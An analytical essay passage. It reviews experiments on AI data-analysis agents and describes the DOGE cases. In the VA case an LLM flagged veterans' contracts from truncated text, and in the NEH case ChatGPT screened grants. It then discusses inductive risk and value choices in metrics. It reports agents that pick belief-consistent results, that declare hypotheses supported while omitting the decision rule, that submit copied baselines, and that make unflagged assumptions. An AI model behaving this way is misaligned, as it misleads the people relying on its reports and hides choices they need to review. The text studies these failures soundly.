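Few users tell an agent to find support for a claim by any means, but many mention what they believe. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether this alone changes the answer. They chose disputed questions from four fields: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question,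 they wrote two personas with opposing beliefs and gave both the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously.

Twenty agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 took each persona. Each agent fitted ten statistical models per round for ten rounds, with the earlier results in view, and then picked one of the 100 models to report. On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported different results on average. For immigration, the gap was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views that had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real relationship. Agents running GPT-5.4 showed similar gaps.

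Because the agents logged all 100 models, Miao and colleagues could see where the beliefs affected the analysis. In the first round, pro- and anti-immigration agents got nearly identical results, but then they began to explore different methods. Analyses based on the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to show that immigration reduces support for welfare, while those based on new arrivals tended to show the opposite. The pro-immigration agents used new arrivals more. One of them attributed a negative estimate to other differences between countries and tried to adjust for them, while an anti-immigration agent treated an almost identical estimate as evidence. At the end, agents on both sides tended to report a result that fit their belief better than their average result did.

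Reviewers passed most of the reports. GPT-5.4 passed 137 of the 160 (86%), and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. The experts often disagreed with one another, so the human figure is rough. They saw only a summary of the reported analysis, as a journal's readers would, so they could not judge how the agent had chosen it from 100 analyses.

Miao and colleagues therefore propose a measure of how unusual a result is among the alternatives. Their m-value is twice the share of acceptable analyses that give a result at least as extreme in the same direction. If 2% of analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, its m-value is 0.04. They calculated m-values for 897 analyses by human teams, comparing them with 4,392 analyses by agents. If the teams had reported typical results, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Selective reporting could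 explain the excess, but so could differences in method, because about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried.

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the same immigration question to two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. These were the most recent models in any of these experiments, though both companies have since released stronger ones. Adding an anti-immigration belief to the prompt changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or their verdicts. The newer models may be harder to sway, but the task was also different. These agents reported a whole set of estimates (53 per run for Claude, 18 for GPT) instead of picking a favourite from 100, and a belief has less opportunity to affect the result when the agent reports everything it tried.

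Claude still changed its conclusions when explicitly asked for supporting results. The share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates barely changed. In these runs, Claude left out the rule for deciding whether the estimates supported the hypothesis. A careful reader could catch this by comparing the conclusion with the numbers above it, but that check doesn't work when an agent has selected the numbers themselves.

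### When the goal itself is unclear

The agents that tested hypotheses were all given a specific question to answer. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the instructions leave even the goal open. They took prediction tasks from two existing benchmarks and removed one essential fact from each task. They call the resulting tasks underspecified, a term that here describes the instructions, whereas D'Amour and colleagues apply it to the training procedure.

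In the first suite, 51 tasks hide what the agent should predict. One original task was to forecast hourly bicycle rentals, recorded in a column called "count". The researchers renamed the column "val_1", added a decoy called "val_2" with the same spread of values, and asked the agent to predict "value". They made most of the decoys about as easy to predict as the real column, so that the data would give no reliable clue. In the first version, agents could not ask questions, but they could say in their answer that the goal was unclear. In the second, they could ask one question of a language model that had been given the answer. Scores run from 0 to 1.

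| Model | Wrong target, no question | Wrong target, one question | Score on the original task | Score, no question | Score, one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

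An agent that guesses between two columns will be wrong about half the time, so the error rates are a poor measure of skill. They show how often a user would have received a working forecast of the wrong thing. On the bicycle task, Gemini 3 Flash assumed that the two columns were casual and registered riders, added them and predicted the total. Its score fell from 0.937 to 0.692, and asking one question restored it.

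In 64% of runs, Gemini 3 Flash stated in its working notes or code that the target was unclear, and GPT-5.4 did so in 30%. But no model invited the user to correct its assumption in more than 4% of its final answers. Four of the five models named the target they had chosen in at least half of their answers, so an attentive user could have spotted the mistake. For this reason, Stoisser and colleagues' description of these choices as "silent commitments" is slightly too strong. Claude Haiku 4.5 named its target in only 12% of its answers.

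In the second suite, 61 tasks state what to predict but not how the predictions will be scored. A good answer under one scoring rule can be poor under another. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to predict which requests for a free pizza would succeed. The hidden rule rewarded ranking the requests by probability, but the agent submitted yes-or-no answers and scored 0.340 instead of 0.589. After it asked about the rule, it scored 0.609.

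Across this suite, the researchers count silent failures in 16% to 62% of runs, a range that combines two problems. In 5% to 18% of runs, the agent built a real model for the wrong scoring rule, and one question cut this to 3% or less. In another 8% to 49%, it made no serious attempt and submitted something like a copied baseline. Four of the five models did this about as often after learning the scoring rule, so the unclear instructions were probably not the main cause. The 5% to 18% range is a better estimate of the harm those instructions did.

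### Getting an agent to ask

An agent avoids most of these mistakes if it asks a single question. The researchers tested two prompts on both the unclear tasks and the original, clear versions. The permissive prompt told the agent that it could ask one question. The conservative prompt added that it should ask only if the task and data did not contain the answer, and that unnecessary questions would count against it. An ideal agent would score 0% in the first two columns below and 100% in the last two.

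| Model | Permissive, target clear | Permissive, scoring clear | Conservative, target unclear | Conservative, scoring unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 95% | 96% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 98% | 87% | 51% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 33% | 94% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 87% | 33% | 0% |

With the permissive prompt, the agents asked questions on nearly all the unclear tasks, but also on most of the clear ones. Many of the unnecessary questions were about style, repeated what the instructions already said, or asked for help with the modelling. A user who gets such questions on every task will soon stop reading them. With the conservative prompt, the agents asked almost no unnecessary questions, but they also stopped asking most of the useful ones about scoring.

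Stoisser and colleagues conclude that no combination of model and prompt asked questions at the right times on both suites. Gemini 3.1 Pro came fairly close under the conservative prompt, asking on 94% of the unclear tasks in one suite and 70% in the other, and never on a clear one. GPT-5.4, also one of the stronger models in the test, asked far less often, so general ability doesn't guarantee that a model will ask when it should. The models' questions in this experiment got immediate and truthful answers, whereas a real manager may be away or may not have thought about the scoring rule either.

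The agents' working notes suggest why scoring was harder than the target. An agent can see in the data that two columns are unlabelled, but nothing there shows that a scoring rule is missing. When the agents could not ask questions, four of the five models never mentioned the missing rule in their notes, and Gemini 3 Flash mentioned it vaguely in 9% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the four, but it asked about most of the same tasks when the prompt allowed a question. Being allowed to ask seems to have made it look for the missing rule.

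## The US veterans' contracts that an AI script marked for cancellation

The agents in those experiments produced estimates and forecasts that nobody used to make real decisions. In March 2025, a software engineer in the US government used a language model to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. The VA provides health care for more than 9 million people at 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and it hires private companies for work ranging from equipment maintenance to medical research.

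The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting group then run by Elon Musk. An executive order of 26 February 2025 required agencies to review their contracts within 30 days and, "where appropriate", end or change them to reduce spending or advance the administration's policies. It included no criteria for identifying contracts worth keeping. The VA had about 90,000 contracts, so its staff would have needed to review 3,000 a day. Lavingia started on 17 March, with 11 days left, and finished the first version of his script the next day, using AI to help write it. He had no experience in health care or government.

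Lavingia called a contract "munchable" if the VA could do without it. The news organisation ProPublica obtained his code and the list of flagged contracts from a source. Its article *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* prints much of the prompt, with comments from experts in AI and government procurement.

### The first 10,000 characters

The script was a fixed program, not an agent, and it sent the model two requests about each contract. The first was for basic facts, such as the vendor, service and value, and the second was for a decision on whether the contract was "munchable". Both requests included only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, or about 2,500 words.

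This cutoff works as a missing-data rule, though it looks like a technical setting. The script dropped everything after the cutoff and treated the opening pages as representative of the whole contract, although those pages usually contain only sparse summary information. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model because the VA already had a contract for it. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could accept inputs more than 50 times as long. Even with the older model, he could have split each document into parts, searched it for the description of the work, or set long contracts aside for a person to read. Each would have taken more time, and he had very little.

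The cutoff also changed how much each criterion mattered. The model was prompted to flag contracts for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) initiatives, which the administration wanted to end, but it flagged very few for this reason. Procurement experts said the first few pages of a contract are unlikely to mention DEI initiatives. A summary usually gives enough detail to judge roughly how close a service is to patient care, so this criterion had far more influence.

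### Contract values

The script used the model to find each contract's total value, even though public databases such as USASpending already had the correct figures. The model sometimes read an outdated version of a contract or picked an irrelevant number from the page. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000, according to ProPublica.

These were plain errors, since no view about veterans' care could make a $35,000 contract worth $34 million. At $34 million each, the 1,100 contracts would have been worth $37.4 billion, more than half of the $67 billion that the VA gave as the value of all its contracts, so anyone who added up the column would have noticed a problem. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the values. The errors probably affected the estimated savings more than they affected the labels, because the criteria for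 munchable contracts hardly mentioned cost. One exception was an instruction to flag maintenance contracts that seemed overpriced, but the prompt gave no information about normal prices.

Even with correct data, someone has to decide what counts as a saving. On 5 March, before Lavingia arrived, the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) announced that it was cancelling 585 contracts worth about $1.8 billion. It had already spent about half of that money, so it could redirect only $900 million.

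### What the prompt meant by munchable

The prompt sorted contracts by their distance from patient care, then added lists of services to cut or keep.

| Kind of contract | Label | What the prompt left open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse | Keep | Which equipment is critical enough for its maintenance to count as care |
| Necessary consultants whose work the VA can't do itself | Keep | Which consultants are necessary |
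| Work "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care | Munchable | How to count the layers |
| Work that employees could easily take over | Munchable | Whether any employees are free to do it |
| DEI initiatives | Munchable | What DEI includes |
| Safety, billing and quality audits | Keep | What to do if an audit also looks like administrative support |

The levels are based on the assumption that a service matters less the further it is from patient care. Brandon Roberts, one of the ProPublica journalists, criticised this in GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, pointing out that the model had no way to know what people working on a contract did. The model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices, with the explanation that the service was several layers away from clinical care and that employees could probably provide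 it. It was following the prompt, so the fault lay mainly in Lavingia's criteria. He could have asked what would stop working if a contract ended. That question would have protected the internet connections, but answering it requires much more knowledge of how a hospital runs.

The model marked more than 500 contracts as "munchable" on the grounds that VA employees could do the work. The prompt's examples of such work included call centres, event planning and basic IT support. "Could" might mean that the VA has people with the right skills, that those people have time, or that using them would be cheaper. Cary Coglianese, who studies government use of AI at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that contractors often do this kind of work more cheaply and that bringing it in-house could draw staff away from patients. An official might prefer permanent employees anyway because their knowledge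 stays in the department. But the VA had a hiring freeze and planned to cut about 80,000 jobs, which made the rule hard to carry out. Lavingia agreed that contractors might be better for some of the services on his list.

Other parts of the prompt conflicted. It protected the maintenance of critical medical equipment but listed "healthcare technology management" as munchable, which in hospitals usually means looking after medical equipment. It also listed casefinding, case abstracts and follow-up, which are standard tasks in running a cancer registry. Someone who knew the field would probably have recognised these terms. Hospital staff later warned that cancelling registry contracts could threaten veterans' care, ProPublica reported, and DOGE had marked one such contract for immediate termination.

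The model also broke explicit rules in the prompt. It flagged many audit and compliance contracts despite a long list of exemptions. In one case, its output described the work as essential for accurate medical records and billing but still labeled it a "soft service", the prompt's term for administrative and consulting work.

Lavingia revised the prompt after seeing some of the results. A section on past errors told the model to flag drug lifecycle management, backup administrative roles and most extensions of renovation contracts. Every correction made the model flag more contracts, and none dealt with contracts it had flagged wrongly. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably found an earlier version not aggressive enough. Deciding how many useful contracts to put at risk to catch one wasteful one is a value choice, and the people making it seem to have looked only at wasteful contracts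 the model had missed.

### When the model found nothing

The first request included an instruction to write "Not found" for any fact the model couldn't find. The published parts of the prompt include no instructions for labelling a contract when important facts are missing. For one contract, the model wrote "Not found" in every field and still labelled it munchable. The model's explanation was that it had no evidence of direct clinical support and was "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services".

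The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients at several VA medical centres. The document described the lifts as critical safety devices. Treating missing information as a reason to cancel puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the contract, much as scoring Clinic B's blank as zero put it on the clinic. The opposite default, keeping any contract that the model can't interpret, would have let some wasteful ones through.

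Lavingia could have avoided both defaults by adding a label for contracts with too little information and asking a person to read them. The prompt already had a similar third label, "N/A", for documents that only modified an existing contract. Human review would have resolved the case of the ceiling lifts, whatever the reviewer thought about government spending.

### What people did with the list

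The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia listed them ahead of the others and gave the list to VA employees. He told ProPublica that nobody cancelled a contract without human review and that he would never recommend following his code blindly. "I'm sure mistakes were made," he said. VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz called the review a "commonsense precedent". He said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and the VA would not cancel services for veterans without a contingency plan.

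Many VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. The wider review was already rushed before the script existed. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. ABC News' *VA begins reversing contract cancellations that support medical care, facilities* reports that the VA had also started to reverse some of its February cancellations a day after celebrating them.

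By June 2025, ProPublica had identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research, another for blood sample analysis, and a third for tools to assess and improve nursing care. This doesn't prove that the script caused the cancellations, because officials could have chosen the same contracts for other reasons.

GIJN notes that the VA had not disclosed AI's role in choosing contracts to cut. But Lavingia had posted a version of the script online in late March with Musk's approval, and some contractors asked him how to keep their contracts. Publishing the code let outsiders examine his choices, but it also made the script easier to game, since a company could mention bedside care in the first 2,500 words of its next contract. Lavingia lost his job in May after speaking to a magazine about his work. He had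 spent just over 50 days at the VA and had also built tools to help with layoffs, according to Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025).

### The inspector general's count

At a congressional forum in June 2025, lawmakers complained that the VA had given them incomplete and inaccurate lists of cancelled contracts. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate veterans' committee had counted 655 cancellations. One contractor, Benjamin Ambrose, told the forum that he had fixed errors between VA computer systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits, and that nobody was left to do that work. Kasperowicz replied that the cancellations would not harm care or benefits.

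Two senators then asked the VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate. According to Mordowanec's *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (2026), the inspector general's September 2026 report examined 2,210 contract actions and found that the VA had terminated 435 of them "for convenience", meaning that ending them was in the government's interest. The VA had reinstated the other 1,775 or never terminated them for convenience. Some of the 435 were only parts of contracts, such as a single order, so this number can't be compared directly with the Democrats' 655. The 2,210 actions are also different from the 2,000 or so contracts that the script flagged, because the inspector general was examining DOGE's termination requests more broadly.

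The 435 terminations were worth about $1.1 billion, not the $120.9 billion the VA first reported, according to Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*. The VA's initial figure was higher than the $67 billion it had given for all its contracts in March 2025, though the script's inflated values may not have been the cause. The inspector general found that the terminations generally complied with the requirements for ending contracts, even though some staff had only hours to do hundreds of reviews, as Heckman (2026) reports in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*. An official can follow those requirements and still have a poor reason for choosing which contract to end.

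### Humanities grants and ChatGPT

DOGE also used AI to review grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, archives and public history. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) described the process in a ruling on 7 May. NEH staff had already rated grants awarded since January 2021 for their connection to DEI and other subjects that the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox of DOGE then gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant that staff had rated "not applicable".

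Fox asked ChatGPT whether the description related "at all" to DEI and limited the answer to a yes or no with a brief explanation. The words "at all" meant that almost any connection would count. He didn't define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, an answer that is hard to defend under any definition. It also answered yes for a project to digitise African American newspapers from the mid-twentieth century. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, didn't consider that project DEI, but someone using a broader definition might. The VA script had also left DEI undefined, but this had little effect because its model usually relied on other criteria.

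McDonald received the final lists without knowing that ChatGPT had written many of the explanations. He told Fox that grants should continue if their explanations showed no connection with DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Their lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived. ChatGPT's output can't explain all of these cancellations, because the lists also used the staff's ratings, and Fox and Cavanaugh were also cutting grants that didn't match the new administration's priorities.

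The judge, Colleen McMahon, found that nothing in the law governing the NEH permitted this process. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the mass termination, and the NEH has begun restoring grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The government had first given the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, none of which mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. Their use became known only after McMahon ordered the government to produce the remaining documents, about 3,700 more.

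## What the cases share and what makes a technical choice a value choice

In each of the eight cases, someone computing a metric had to make a choice that the specification left open. The table shows one such choice from each case.

| Choice | Who made it | Disclosed? | What it changed | How it came to light | Who corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital model: fill missing tests with one mean or separate means by race | Researchers | Yes, but few clinical papers explain such choices | Which group's high-risk patients the model missed more often | The researchers compared both versions | Nobody; it was an experiment |
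| Upstart's loans: which of two models to use | The company | To an outside monitor | The gap in approvals for Black applicants | A campaign group questioned the use of education data | Nobody; the two sides reached an impasse |
| Human Development Index: a geometric mean | UNDP | The formula, but not the prices it implies | The price of a year of life, and some ranks | An economist worked out the prices | Nobody; UNDP kept the formula |
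| Facebook: an angry reaction counts as five likes | Staff | No | Which posts ranked higher | Journalists obtained internal documents | Facebook, which cut the weight to zero |
| Amsterdam schools: a new lottery number at each school | OSVO, the schools' association | Yes | About 630 fewer first choices, but fewer very low placements | Families saw swaps they couldn't make | OSVO, under pressure from parents and the city council |
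| Donor lungs: the curve for blood-type points | An OPTN committee | Yes, in terms few readers would have understood | Type O patients' share of transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4% | The OPTN's own monitoring | The OPTN, about six months later |
| Red-card data: how to calculate standard errors | AI agents | Usually | Probably the verdict on referee bias | Researchers compared about 200 scripts | Nobody; it was an experiment |
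| Veterans' contracts: read only the first 10,000 characters | One engineer | By the engineer, not by the VA | Which contracts the model marked for cancellation | A source gave ProPublica the code | Left to VA reviewers |

Most of these choices had respectable reasons and showed little sign of bad intent. OSVO wanted to spread disappointment more evenly, and the OPTN wanted patients with equally few suitable donors to get equal points.

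Publishing a choice also did not make its effects obvious. UNDP published its formula and the OPTN its curve, but someone still had to calculate the monetary value the formula implied for a year of life in Zimbabwe, or count the transplants by blood type.

The cases differ most in what happened next. The OPTN and OSVO had the authority to change their metrics and could see who was losing. No one is denied a lung transplant or a school place when a geometric mean lowers a country's rank, and UNDP has kept its formula for 16 years. The table contains only choices that somebody noticed or went looking for, so it can't show how common such choices are.

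### When is the evidence strong enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't keep values out of their answers. This contradicts a traditional view of science, that values may guide only which questions researchers study and what governments do with the answers. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

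A simple formula expresses the idea. Suppose wrongly accepting a hypothesis costs a, and wrongly rejecting it costs b. Accepting it has the lower expected cost when

probability that it is true > a / (a + b)

If selling a bad batch of buckles is four times as bad as scrapping a good one, the maker should accept a batch when the probability that it is good is above 80%. If releasing an unsafe batch of the drug is 999 times as bad as discarding a safe one, the threshold is 99.9%. More testing can change the probability, but it doesn't determine how bad each mistake would be.

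Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that it arises well before scientists reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, classify their observations or decide whether to discard unreliable data. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats the pollutant dioxin for two years. Pathologists later re-examined the same slides of the female rats' livers twice. The table shows how many rats they judged to have tumours.

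| Daily dose (nanograms per kg) | 1978, Dow | 1980, for the US environmental regulator | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree on every slide, so they voted. A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin, while one who treats them all as cancerous will raise false alarms, and companies may pay for controls they don't need. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this, because the two higher doses caused other liver damage visible on the slides. Douglas allows values only to help decide which mistake to risk when the evidence is unclear, not to count as evidence that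 a growth is cancerous.

These judgments affected how dangerous dioxin looked, and Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 reading. They didn't determine whether dioxin appeared to cause tumours at all. In all three readings, rats given the two higher doses had significantly more tumours than undosed rats.

Clinic B's missing complaint data poses the same problem. The clinic has a true complaint rate, and an agent that fills the blank with a guess risks sending the staff to the wrong place.

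### Claims that mix fact and value

Inductive risk explains the choice of weights less well, because there is no true weight for the agent to get wrong. Alexandrova's concept of a mixed claim, from *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, fits better. A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable depends on a value judgment. An example is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being." Psychologists variously define well-being as a good balance of positive over negative emotions, satisfaction with one's life, or flourishing.

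How a term is defined can decide the result. Alexandrova cites Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton's 2010 finding that a high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether economic growth makes people better off then depends on which of the two a government measures. "The neediest clinics have the longest waits" is also a mixed claim, because someone has to define need before comparing the clinics' waits.

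The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could keep such judgments out of their work by saying, in effect, "if well-being means life satisfaction, then income improves it" and taking no position on whether well-being does mean life satisfaction. Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose which definitions to study, because nobody can study them all. Value judgments also come up throughout the work, so a scientist would have to keep stopping to consult a philosopher. She adds that scientists' factual knowledge can improve their judgments. For example, psychologists who know what happens to orphans in institutions have good grounds for treating attachment as part of a child's well-being.

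That last point also applies to metrics. An implementer who knows how hospitals work may choose better than the official who commissioned the ranking. Alexandrova worries that experts will impose a definition that the people they study have good reason to reject, or won't notice that they have made a value judgment. She quotes a UK Treasury economist who said, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" An agent that uses equal weights out of habit also makes a value judgment without noticing it.

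### Can the analyst leave the values to someone else?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is instead of accepting or rejecting it. A scientist testing a batch of polio vaccine may not know whether it is for children or pet monkeys. The same probability of safety could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so the scientist has no single threshold to apply.

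Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, which is also uncertain. The philosopher Gregor Betz responds that an analyst who doubts the 95% can give a range instead, or say only what the evidence doesn't rule out, and can keep weakening the statement until nobody could reasonably doubt it. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which explicitly states the uncertainty of its findings. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* (John, 2015) answers that even this panel has to "translate" claims.

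The clinic ranking is a harder test for both replies because the manager needs one list. Suppose the agent estimates from similar clinics a 45% chance that B's complaints exceed 27 per 1,000, the level at which B overtakes C, and follows Jeffrey's advice by reporting this figure. If the manager thinks wrongly passing over either clinic would be equally bad, she should put C first. If wrongly passing over B would be twice as bad, perhaps because B might have to close, she should put B first at any probability above one in three.

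Jeffrey's advice works well here, provided the manager reads the report before the staff are sent. The agent supplies the evidence, and she decides which mistake is worse. If the agent's ranking instead goes straight into a staffing program, the agent must put one clinic first, and choosing the likelier one amounts to treating both mistakes as equally bad.

Jeffrey's advice doesn't help with the weights, because there is no probability that waiting time should count for 60%. An agent that followed Betz could truthfully report that any of the three clinics might come first, depending on the method. The manager would learn something from this, but she still wouldn't have a list. The agent couldn't settle the matter by counting methods either. C comes first in four of the six calculations in the original example, but adding more methods could change that majority.

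*What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* (Carrier, 2021) proposes that advisers state values as separate premises and prepare several policy packages for different goals. The agent could give the manager one list that puts shorter waits first and another that puts filling empty posts first. She would find these lists easier to use than a statement that everything depends on the method. But four gaps with three options each give 81 combinations, so the agent would still have to select a few, much as Nagel's scientists have to select their definitions.

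Asking more people doesn't remove the problem either. If the agent polled the staff of all three clinics, it would need a rule for combining their answers. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues that choosing such a rule is itself a moral decision. The OPTN had to make that decision when it turned 196 people's answers into weights for lung patients.

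### A test for value choices

These arguments suggest a practical test. An implementation choice is a value choice if:

1. more than one option is defensible;
2. the options give different people different outcomes; and
3. neither the evidence nor the purpose of the specification settles which option is right.

The first condition excludes bugs, such as dividing vacancies by 100 when the manager's scale ends at 50. An agent can often check the second by running the program both ways. For the third, it has to consider the manager's goal as well as what she wrote. She wants to send staff where the need is greatest, which rules out dropping Clinic B just because one cell is blank.

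Evidence may fail to settle a choice because there is no fact to discover, as with the weights, or because it arrives too late. B's complaint rate is a fact, but an agent that has to act before anyone knows it must choose which mistake to risk.

A random seed meets the conditions because any seed is defensible, two seeds can send a hospital's nurse to different patients, and no evidence favours either seed if the models score equally. But until someone looks at the results, nobody's values favour either seed. The hospital's value choice is whether to let a single draw decide or have doctors review the patients on whom the models disagree. Once a developer has compared the results, picking a seed means knowingly choosing which patients the nurse will see.

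*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) draws on an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang that explains why a coin toss suits some of these choices and not others. Before anyone has seen the results, two seeds are equal, so tossing a coin between them is reasonable. Two sets of weights may instead be what Chang calls "on a par". Neither is better, but they are good in very different ways, and it may matter a great deal which one the manager picks. If she tossed a coin, she would give up the chance to decide what the extra staff are for.

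Rounding usually fails the second condition. With B reweighted, rounding the clinics' scores to two decimal places leaves their order unchanged, while rounding to one makes B and C tie. The gap between them is equivalent to six days of C's waiting time, which the manager may think is too little to justify sending all the staff to B. But rounding to one decimal place could also erase a gap of almost 30 days. The number of decimal places is therefore a value choice only when scores are close.

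Whether handling missing data involves a value choice depends on what the blank means. Reading FICO's code for "never paid late" as a number of months is an error, but deciding how many points to give an empty credit record is a value choice. Choosing between the two imputation methods in the intensive care study is also a value choice, because the resulting models were about equally accurate and better evidence wouldn't settle how to share the remaining mistakes between the groups.

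### How much difference do these choices make?

Many choices that meet the test have small effects, and the most debated ones may not be the most important. ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance issues, are an example. Correlations between six major agencies' ESG ratings range from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.99 for different agencies' credit ratings of the same companies.

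In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) traced this disagreement to its sources, using the six agencies' 2014 ratings of 924 companies. They sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices, and averaged each agency's scores for a company in each category. They then used regression to estimate the weight each agency gave each category. The estimated formulas reproduced the agencies' ratings with 79% to 99% accuracy, so the researchers could divide the disagreement into three parts.

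| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% |
| Scope | One agency counts lobbying and another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weight | Two agencies count labour practices, but one counts them more | 6% |

The results were similar with a different set of categories and with ratings from 2017. Most of the disagreement would remain even if every agency adopted the same weights. By analogy, the health manager might do better to ask how each clinic counts complaints than to debate the weights.

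But the 6% doesn't measure how much values matter. Leaving lobbying out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, and an agency that judges the treatment of workers by turnover rather than lawsuits has taken a view on what treating workers well means. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, note that a program for planning public transport might represent a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level. A planner who relied on it couldn't tell whether a passenger in a wheelchair can board, whatever weights the program used.

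Some of the disagreement over measurement probably has nothing to do with principles. Berg and colleagues found that a company with a high score in one category tended to get high scores from the same agency in the others. This tendency accounted for 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. The shares are averages over many companies, so an effect could still be large in a particular case. In the clinic example, only the change in weights put Clinic A first.

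Some choices in the other cases also had little effect. Amsterdam's two lotteries produced almost the same average satisfaction, and standard computer arithmetic changed no decisions in the rounding experiment. Alexandrova recommends checking whether a finding holds under all the main definitions in dispute. If it does, researchers don't need to settle which one is right. An agent can check a ranking the same way, although an unchanged average isn't enough if different people end up at the bottom.

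### When do arbitrary decisions wrong people?

If an equally accurate model would have approved someone's loan, the lender has no good reason to prefer the model that refused it. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that such arbitrariness is not usually morally wrong in itself. It becomes wrong when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, and so shut a person out of a wide range of opportunities.

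Suppose 10,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to three lenders, and each lender's model wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the models' mistakes are independent, about 10 people get three refusals. If all three lenders use the same model, 1,000 people get three refusals. The lenders issue 3,000 wrongful refusals either way. With a shared model, the other 9,000 applicants get three offers each, but most of them need only one loan.

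Real lenders fall somewhere between these extremes. They rely on files from the same three credit bureaus, so a thin file looks thin to all of them. Lenders would reduce the overlap if they deliberately chose different models from among the equally accurate ones, but this wouldn't help an applicant whose file leads every model to a wrong prediction.

A single arbitrary decision can still be wrong if whoever makes it owes others a reason, as public agencies usually do. A company that lost its contract because a script read only the first 2,500 words could fairly object even if it had plenty of other customers. A school lottery is also arbitrary, but the school has too few places and can explain why it draws lots among pupils with equal claims. There was no such justification for the VA script to ignore the rest of a contract.

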